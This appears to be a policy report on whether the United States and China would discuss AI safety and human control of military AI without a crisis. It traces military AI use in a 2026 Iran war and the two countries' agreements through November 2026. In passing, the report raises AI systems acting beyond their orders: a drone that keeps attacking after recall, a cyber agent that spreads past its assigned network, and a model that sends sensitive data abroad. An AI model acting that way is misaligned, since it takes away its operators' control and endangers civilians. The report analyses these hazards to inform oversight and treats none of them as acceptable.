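# Would rival governments and militaries discuss AI safety and control without a crisis?

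## What would rival militaries discuss about AI, and what counts as a crisis?

The armed forces of the United States, China and many other states now use artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their governments have begun to talk to one another about its dangers. The United States and China matter most because they are the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, and each plans for a possible war with the other. Whether such rivals would discuss AI safety and human control before a disaster forces them to depends on what there is to discuss, what kind of talks count, and how strictly we define "quickly" and "crisis".

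### Where militaries use AI now

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists the main military uses of AI: collecting and analyzing intelligence, supporting commanders' decisions, recommending targets, command and control, routine office work, and operating machines that maneuver and find targets on their own. Cyber operations belong with these, since a military can use AI programs to search an opponent's networks for weaknesses and to search its own networks for the same weaknesses first.

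The US military has used AI more extensively in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, than in any earlier war, as Wang wrote in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (2026). The central system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It ranks possible targets, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a plan of attack, including the munitions. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. After a strike, Maven takes in the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

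AI speeds up military operations. US forces in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

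Some military AI runs on commercial products. Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024, though the US government has since barred Anthropic from military work. The Trump administration disclosed in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, 2026). So military systems are already hard to separate from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

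The dispute is about a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts are higher. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the building was the intended point of impact, and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the finding, and by November 26 the Pentagon had still not released its own.

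AI's role in the strike is unclear. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cited former military officials who blamed people. They said the site, inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Reviewers missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images, and an internet search would have turned up the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators also found that staff had missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and that computer systems did not exchange data. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended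 the school site. The retired general David Petraeus believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion and not the finding of an inquiry.

These accounts are compatible, because people can leave an outdated entry in a database, software can rank it and propose it as a target, and a hurried officer can approve it. That matters for any talks about human control, which means that a person with authority decides what an AI system does in a military operation and can stop it. If Petraeus is right, a person decided at Minab, but that person may not have had a real chance to stop the strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". US Central Command, which runs the war, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva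 World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

### Four hazards that rivals might discuss

An AI system may act outside its orders. A drone could continue an attack after its operators recall it, or a cyber agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps without supervision) could spread beyond the network its operators chose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September 2026 covered uncontrolled AI agents, as Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Bessent also described a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Militaries could usefully tell each other how they would halt a runaway system and whether they would warn the other side.

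The other side may also misread what an AI system does as a deliberate attack, because a malfunctioning drone looks the same from outside as one following its instructions. China's government listed "strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes. People make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Faster machines leave people less time to work out what just happened. Software that compares more data than a crew can might instead prevent some errors by recognizing an airliner sooner, but it would help only the side that owns it, and the rival would learn nothing from it about that side's intentions.

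The gravest case is nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan's worry applies even if both sides keep that promise, because AI can enter earlier in the chain, where software sorts sensor data, assesses whether a launch is under way and suggests responses to a leader who has minutes to choose. The leader still decides, but based on what the software passed on, which is the Minab problem with far higher stakes. Chinese analysts told Wang in May 2026 that the two sides might move toward discussing the 2024 understanding in more detail.

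As powerful models spread to terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, both governments face a common opponent. In May 2026 Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). By October Bessent was warning of cyber and biological threats from Chinese models that anyone can download, which he called "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and free of guardrails. This American official's account casts the problem as a Chinese one, but the interest in solving it looks mutual, because a pathogen or a piece of malicious code built with a Chinese model could do damage in China too.

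Finance officials and civilian regulators can discuss runaway AI agents and misuse by non-state groups. Misread attacks and nuclear command are matters for the armed forces, and progress on the civilian subjects does not by itself bring military officers into the talks.

### Four forms of contact

"Talks" can mean anything from a seminar to a treaty. The least formal kind is unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, where scholars, company scientists, retired officers and former officials meet but cannot commit their governments. For example, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who now works at a think tank, could bring deep knowledge to such a meeting but no official authority. Because participants lack that authority, they can try out ideas that a serving official could not mention without seeming to concede them, and then report the response back home.

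In an official exchange of views (Track I), participants speak for their governments, usually as diplomats, ministers or defense officials. They can raise concerns and ask questions without having to promise anything. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 nominally takes this form. The US calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's official term for all AI, whatever its ability. The officials who prepared the dialogue, Bessent and He, run economic policy.

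Confidence-building measures require more, because someone has to carry them out afterwards. Lonergan defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make tension and accidental escalation less likely by reducing opacity and helping rivals communicate. They do not limit weapons. Foreign and defense ministries usually negotiate them, and duty officers, pilots and ship captains carry them out. The American and Chinese militaries already have one, a set of rules for safe encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their delegations met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and reviewed the past year's practice under these rules, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). An incident channel, a designated line through which one government warns or questions another about a serious AI incident, would be the same type of measure.

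Arms control limits weapons or their use, usually with verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping the agreement. It involves the most people: negotiators, military staffs who must accept the limits, intelligence agencies and inspectors who check them, and often a legislature that must ratify the text. Lonergan does not count the 2026 American and Chinese plans as arms control, because they restrain neither side's AI and contain nothing to enforce or verify.

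The 2024 nuclear pledge doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Like arms control, it concerns how a state may use a weapon, but it includes no way to verify compliance and created no routine for officers to follow. Leaders can make such a promise quickly. When asking whether rivals would talk, the pledge counts as an official exchange that produced a sentence both sides agreed on.

### What "quickly" means

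Speed needs three separate measurements:

1. From proposal to first meeting: the time between one government's specific offer to discuss a subject and the first session at which both discuss it.
2. From first meeting to agreed text: the time until both sides accept the same commitment in writing, even a single sentence.
3. From agreed text to working mechanism: the time until the thing exists, with named staff, a tested line and someone who answers.

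A single figure for how long the AI incident channel took would hide where the delay lies. The US proposal became public around September 21, 2026, when ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) appeared, and US officials had already raised it with the Chinese side in person. Within days, the White House's published summary of the Trump-Xi summit listed an agreement to form the channel. Yet on November 10, more than six weeks later, Bessent was still describing it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The agreement came very quickly, but the time to a working channel can't yet be measured.

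The November pledge on military AI has the same gap. Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should take part in military AI decisions. Eight days later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

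Even the starting point can be unclear. On October 3, after the White House had listed the channel as agreed, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process. Governments also make offers in private, so a first interval that seems to outsiders to have lasted a week may have lasted months.

### What "without a crisis" means

In the strict sense, a crisis is an acute event that makes leaders fear war or disaster within days or weeks. People often use the word more loosely, so this report sorts cases into four grades.

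| Grade | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Leaders fear war or disaster within days or weeks | The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 |
| Alarming event that harms nobody | Something has gone wrong, and a repeat could be worse | Kimi's transfer of Chinese data |
| Foreseen hazard with a date | Experts know the danger and when it will arrive | The year-2000 computer bug |
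| General concern | Worry without an event or a deadline behind it | China's 2021 paper on military AI |

Talks between rivals count as happening "without a crisis" unless an acute crisis led to them. Talks that begin because a model leaked data would therefore count, but the hotline between Washington and Moscow does not, because it followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before a first AI crisis.

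It is still hard to say what counts as a crisis, first because that depends on leaders' fear, which governments hide. A readout may describe a calm exchange between people who had been badly frightened the week before, and the records that would reveal their fear can stay closed for decades.

Governments can also have several motives for talking. Bessent said the Kimi incident had helped make the Chinese realize how powerful the technology is. But the two governments had been discussing guardrails since at least May, and he also attributed Beijing's interest partly to the American lead in AI. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

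Old crises are also hard to classify. A crisis that ended ten years ago may have taught both sides to communicate, and so contributed to later talks that began when there was no crisis. The fairest test is whether an acute crisis was under way or had only just passed when one side proposed the talks. The answer should also include the date of the last crisis.

Minab fits none of the four grades. It killed scores of children, so it was not a harmless alarm, and it was a disaster for their families, but it did not make American or Chinese leaders fear war with each other. When Wang described calls for Trump and Xi to discuss safe military AI at their May summit, the war in Iran was part of the background because it showed what the technology now does. Talks that grew out of those calls would have started during the war in Iran, but without a crisis between the United States and China.

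## Why would a government talk to its rival before anything has gone wrong?

Two countries can share an interest in each other's safety even while they prepare to fight. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss. Both countries could lose, which gave them something to cooperate on. Neither wanted a false alarm, a panic or a third country to draw it into war. Both would also be safer if striking first brought less of an advantage, because that advantage is itself a reason to attack when tensions are high.

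The economist Thomas Schelling developed the argument with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes their three aims for arms control: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. None of these requires fewer weapons. In his essay, Schelling accepted that cooperation might even cost money, for example if both sides bought missiles that could survive a surprise attack, so that commanders had no reason to fire in a hurry.

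Schelling wrote that "this common interest does not depend on trust and good faith." Pretending to trust each other might even get in the way, because governments that admit their distrust can see more clearly what they both want to avoid. Sheehan (2026) applies much the same reasoning to AI in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two share enough information to help each other do this better.

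### Four motives

Avoiding an accidental war is the oldest motive and the closest to Schelling's. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), ask what would happen if an AI system attacked the wrong computer network, or if one country's drone ship collided with the other's. They expect talking beforehand would help each side tell an accident from an intended attack. Some Chinese experts share this worry, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who raised it in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

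Schelling's essay explains that the two sides would use such talks to settle who contacts whom, think through what evidence would reassure the other after a false alarm, and place people where they could check a claim within hours. This work is slow, and there would be no time to do it after an accident.

Governments also talk to learn what their rivals are doing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going". Schelling illustrated why this matters by imagining a country that feels secure as long as its enemy has fewer than twice as many missiles as it does. If the country can count the enemy's missiles, it can stop building at a modest level. Otherwise, it may feel that no number is enough. Sheehan argues similarly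 that leaders who know nothing about the other side's AI testing will assume it does none. An official's assurance proves little, but a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

Reputation seems to have mattered to Beijing. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials first gave the American proposal to discuss AI safety a "cold shoulder". He says they later realized that the world expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers, and that they would give up little by agreeing to talk. Stokes and Remler see a similar benefit for Washington, which would look responsible if China walked out. But a government gets most of this benefit when it announces the talks, so reputation is a better reason to start them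 than to maintain them, for example by staffing a duty desk at night.

The last motive is to keep powerful models away from third parties. When Xiao called for cooperation, she also cited the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state groups. The protocol that Bessent announced in May addressed the same danger. The two governments may not be equally worried about it. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists and more about the United States. Gewirtz called that "a bad take", because the Chinese Communist Party plans for the worst in everything. Their disagreement matters because if only one government is worried, the other could ask for something in return for cooperating.

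Even without terrorists, each country would suffer from the other's failures. Tech Policy Press cited an estimate that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

### A worked calculation

Suppose that a government cares only about accidental war. Talks then pay when

p(q1 − q2)L > c

Here p is the yearly chance that an AI incident crosses from one rival's systems or forces to the other's. The other side mistakes such an incident for an attack with probability q1 if there is no channel and q2 if there is one. L is the loss from that mistake, and c is the yearly cost of talking.

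The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose p is 4%, q1 is 10%, q2 is 5% and L is $1 trillion. The yearly benefit of talking is then 0.04 × (0.10 − 0.05) × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Staff, travel and equipment cost $20 million. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh count an incident channel among the cheapest instruments available to either government.

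Most of c, the cost of holding talks, is political. An opinion article in Asia Times (2023) compared American requests for military channels with China to those of "a desperate suitor", and a leader who expects that kind of attack may prefer to avoid the subject. If the leader would give up $3 billion of public benefit to avoid the attack, and the country would spend $20 million on the talks, the total cost is $3.02 billion. The talks then do not happen, although they would bring the country $2 billion, or $100 for every dollar spent on them.

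| Invented scenario | Perceived p | Yearly benefit | Cost c | Do talks pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | $2 billion | $3.02 billion | No |
| Alarm that harms nobody | 8% | $4 billion | $3.02 billion | Yes |
| Calm, with a summit already planned | 4% | $2 billion | $1.02 billion | Yes |
| Acute crisis | 12% | $6 billion | $1.02 billion | Yes |

A crisis changes both sides of the inequality. Frightened leaders put p higher, even if the true risk hasn't changed. The political cost falls because critics who would have called talks weak now ask why there are none. With these numbers, either change is enough on its own, so a harmless alarm or a convenient summit can lead to talks without a crisis. If the political cost were $5 billion, the alarm would not be enough.

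A crisis can make it harder for rivals to talk, because a call to the enemy can look like surrender if people have died. Foreign Affairs (2023) reported that Beijing saw answering the military hotline as a sign of weakness, and that nobody in China picked up when US officials called about a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023.

The inequality leaves out a good deal. It has to hold for both governments, each using its own estimates, so the less willing one decides whether talks happen. The leader suffers the political damage immediately, while the loss would fall on the whole country and perhaps on a successor. The inequality also assumes that the other side answers. If it answers only half the time, the benefit in the summit scenario drops to $1 billion, which is no longer enough to justify the talks. This is a realistic worry, since Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective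 Use of Military Hotlines* describes a Chinese pattern of avoiding communication during crises.

The formula also leaves out the other three motives, which would add to the benefit. Nobody knows L, and if the mistake could lead to nuclear war, anyone can make talks seem worthwhile by choosing a large enough value for it. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what might change a government's mind than for proving that it should talk.

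### Does a safety channel encourage risk-taking?

The calculation kept p fixed, but a channel might change it by making a military less careful. Some Chinese officials have made roughly this argument about the US military. According to Foreign Affairs, they saw dialogue as a safety net that let American ships and aircraft keep operating near China without fear of the consequences, and they expected silence to make the Americans more careful. Fortune (2023) reported a related suspicion that Washington wanted a hotline so that it could talk its way out of trouble after a provocation.

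The objection is sound in principle. Without a channel, the expected yearly loss in the example is 0.04 × 0.10 × $1 trillion, or $4 billion. A channel halves the chance of a misreading, so incidents would have to more than double, from 4% to over 8% a year, for it to do more harm than good. Including the $1.02 billion cost of the summit scenario lowers that threshold to about 6%. More generally, the channel reduces expected losses as long as p grows by a smaller factor than q1/q2. A channel that barely reduces misreading could therefore do harm even if it made people only slightly bolder.

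How much bolder a channel makes people has to be measured, and the Chinese argument includes no measurements. The argument is also about patrols, which commanders send deliberately. Malfunctions are unintended, so a line for reporting them gives less cover for provocation. Elmgren and Koh would keep the line limited in this way by sending clearly hostile acts by states through other channels.

Beijing's conduct suggests that its willingness to talk depends on how likely it thinks war is. Foreign Affairs reports that in the last six months of Trump's first term, Chinese officers feared an American attack and repeatedly contacted their US counterparts. The chief of the People's Liberation Army's joint staff spoke twice with General Mark Milley, the top US officer. By 2023 Beijing thought war was unlikely and could safely stay silent.

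AI complicates such talks because warning a rival about a danger also reveals the sender's own progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models competing laboratories and finds that those with a valuable lead hide more of the hazards they discover, since a warning may spur competitors to try to catch up. The warnings that laboratories do choose to give still lower the expected risk of accidents, and a confidential channel reduces competitors' efforts to catch up. This theory about laboratories may not apply to states, but it favors private communication over public announcements.

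### Would talks reward the rival or slow the leader?

Some American critics think that diplomacy encourages accommodation to Beijing, or that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. Stokes and Remler answer that officials can use a meeting to deliver a threat as well as a concession, and that explaining how the United States would respond to an act can deter it. This answers the first objection better than the second. They themselves describe China as having a poor record on earlier agreements, such as the 2015 cybersecurity deal. The second objection applies to a binding limit on military AI, but much less to a channel for talks that doesn't limit either side's weapons.

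The leader also has a selfish reason to help. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. By contrast, players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. The two results differ on when the danger comes, but in both it comes from the trailing side, which is least likely to have the leader's safety methods.

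Sharing those methods can strengthen the rival, because learning to test a model for a dangerous ability may help someone build that ability. Sheehan proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be one "that we would want even our adversaries to adopt". The principle is sensible, though nobody can measure safety to within a few percent. The talks would be even harder to justify if the rival demanded chips in return for safety, and Sheehan would walk away in that case.

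### Would talks serve espionage?

Rival governments would discuss AI safety without a crisis, to some extent. Chu, arguing for dialogue, said it would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese security official could cite that as a reason not to take part. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists exposing sensitive information and giving a malicious partner opportunities to do harm among the main risks of cooperation.

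Better information can intensify a race as well as calm it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show that two states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may compete more when they learn they are close. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to keep to a safe pace.

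Governments can limit what they reveal by choosing the subject carefully. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests that the two sides could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, without sharing specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data. A malfunction notice can reveal even less, perhaps only that a drone is out of control and where it is heading.

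### Could words without verification lull a government?

Pacific Forum (2022) published a warning that another hotline would give "false hope" of settling disputes faster in a crisis. Worse, although the formula counts accidents that look like attacks, a government could also report a real attack as an accident and gain a few hours while the other side waits.

A sensible duty officer would therefore treat a message as one piece of evidence and keep watching the radar. Sheehan likewise wants confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology, without trusting its intentions. Schelling went further, arguing that restraint could hold without any inspection as long as each side expected the other to stop when it stopped. His example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement. The Soviet Union resumed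 testing in September 1961, a year after the essay appeared. The unverified pause had lasted almost three years, which is useful, but a government that had counted on it lasting longer would have been unprepared.

### Do governments need a shock first?

Many people expect that rival governments will need a crisis before they talk. Foreign Affairs reported in 2023 that more and more Chinese strategists thought the United States and China would have to go through something like the Cuban missile crisis before they could negotiate the terms of their coexistence. This forecast is partly a bargaining position, since some Chinese policymakers also hoped that a crisis would help them set rules for US forces near China. A government that believes a crisis must come first has less reason to talk beforehand, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

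Case histories that start from famous agreements can mislead, because they leave out the crises that produced no talks or ended them. China suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical value for both sides as what keeps a dialogue going. None of these depends on a crisis, though what sustains talks may differ from what starts them.

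It also matters whether an event changed the mind of an unwilling government or only gave willing governments a date for talks or an excuse they could use at home. A sudden reversal by the reluctant side suggests that the event caused the talks, while a proposal made before the event suggests that it was only a convenient occasion for them.

The 2026 talks had both causes and occasions. Trump's officials had mocked AI safety, and Gewirtz dates their change of mind to the weeks after Anthropic began briefing them on Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack capabilities that it released to a limited group in April. Mythos therefore looks like a cause of Washington's interest, though it was an alarm rather than a crisis. It can't explain Beijing's first interest, though it may have strengthened it, because China had already raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in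 South Korea in October 2025, according to Stokes and Remler. The summits were occasions for the two governments to act on that interest. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit in September, which had been scheduled since at least May.

Biden's officials got Beijing to discuss AI without anything like Mythos, but it took them a long time. This fits the calculation that persistence and a summit can make talks politically easier, but a scare does so faster.

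Schelling thought a severe crisis could transform both sides' attitudes to arms control within days. Their ability to agree on anything would then depend on how much they had worked out beforehand, so even a government that expects no agreement without a crisis has a reason to start talking early.

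## What have the United States and China agreed on AI since 2023?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States, China or both announced an agreement on AI five times, each time after their presidents met. Between those meetings, officials held two sessions on AI, in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026.

### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement on November 15, 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and on making it safer. Even this agreement took work, since Biden's officials had at first been rebuffed, as Gewirtz described.

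The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Woodside. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Those experts were poorly placed to answer the Americans' questions, and Washington rejected their request. The two governments never held a second round.

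Singer concludes that the Geneva meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress", but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says it led to the nuclear agreement in November. The evidence for that link is thin, because the United States was already asking for such a commitment twelve days before the meeting. On May 2, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

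In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is the most precise agreement the two countries have reached on AI, since it requires a human to make one specific decision. It was probably also easy to agree to, as neither side had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. The statement on military AI covers far more activity but doesn't commit either country to anything specific.

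Lima came six months after Geneva. When Biden left office two months later, officials had no routine to keep going.

### The gap in 2025

Trump escalated a trade war with China in 2025, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks that year. China approached Trump in South Korea that October, but no dialogue followed over the winter.

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither could make commitments for the Chinese government, but people in such positions rarely campaign abroad for something their government opposes.

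### Beijing and New York

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the trip's three most important achievements and described them narrowly, as a way to keep powerful models from non-state groups. Later, on May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but he named no particular risks. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda when he said that both countries should "check brakes before setting off".

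Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations saw a similar mismatch in the two governments' accounts of the whole summit: "Washington came away advertising deals. Beijing came away advertising a doctrine." The mismatch left it unclear who would set the agenda on AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai warned at the time that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined.

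Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen. In July Reuters reported that the two sides were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) later described a planned session only on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. But a White House official told Reuters there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September."

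On Sunday, September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, during the eighth round of their trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, after three paragraphs on trade. China's Commerce Ministry later called the discussion the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. That description is consistent with both Reuters' sources, who expected AI talks, and the White House official, who denied there would be an AI meeting. As of December 6, 2026, Geneva is the only publicly known official session that the two governments have devoted to AI alone.

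Choosing trade officials had practical advantages because, as analysts at Fudan University noted, the trade teams met often and had a stable channel. Diplomacy and science communication, by contrast, had shaped the 2024 round. The analysts also expected the new dialogue to lean toward trade matters such as export controls. If they are right, the demand that divided the two sides in Geneva will come up again, this time before the officials who negotiate tariffs. Xinhua named no military officer among the participants.

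### What the two governments published in September

Late on September 25, the White House published a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included a dialogue and an incident channel on AI. Earlier that day, Kelly and colleagues had written that the visit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. The Chinese government published its own account on September 26. The table compares the two passages on AI, which both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

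| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

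The sentences match so closely that negotiators almost certainly worked from a shared draft. The word "next" shows that both governments counted the New York conversation as the first session. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while "in November" would not. In November, accounts still differed on whether the dialogue already existed or the two sides had only agreed to set it up. Bessent said in a speech that month that the United States had begun the dialogue, but Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that he said the countries were "currently establishing" it.

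The White House announced that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government published its English text within a day and used "AI" throughout the passage. The term itself is unimportant, but the Chinese government did not act as if it had made the agreement that the White House announced.

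Neither passage defines an incident or specifies what each side would have to tell the other. They also omit human control, which Xi had raised during the visit. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. The Chinese statement covered military matters elsewhere, including a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

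### Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on November 10, 2026, Bessent described what the United States expected from the dialogue. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology, and open a direct line for serious incidents. He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

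Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. This time the two governments' accounts have little in common. The American account comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, which Lawder and Chiacu reported. The Chinese account is the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Point | Bessent, November 20 | Chinese readout, November 19 |
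|---|---|---|
| Who made the commitment | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi said what the two countries "should" do |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| Role of people | Humans "involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Limit on scope | "Major" actions, in part of the statement | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Absent from the reported interview | Absent |

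The Chinese readout records an agreement between the two sides to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Chinese officials could have presented the line on AI as an agreement too, but they attributed it to Xi alone.

Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi, and Trump's assent to it, as a military agreement. The September dispute over names is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But Beijing may also have agreed to more than it wanted to publish. In Lima it had already accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so a broader promise about military operations would not have been a large further step. The published evidence can't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that, unlike in Lima, the two governments have not published the same commitment on military AI.

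Even the Chinese account has two English versions. The one on the government's website uses "safety risks", and the one Xinhua posted 44 minutes later uses "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, so the difference is probably a translator's choice, not a change of policy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement differently, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the readout nor the reported interview. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its version deserves little weight.

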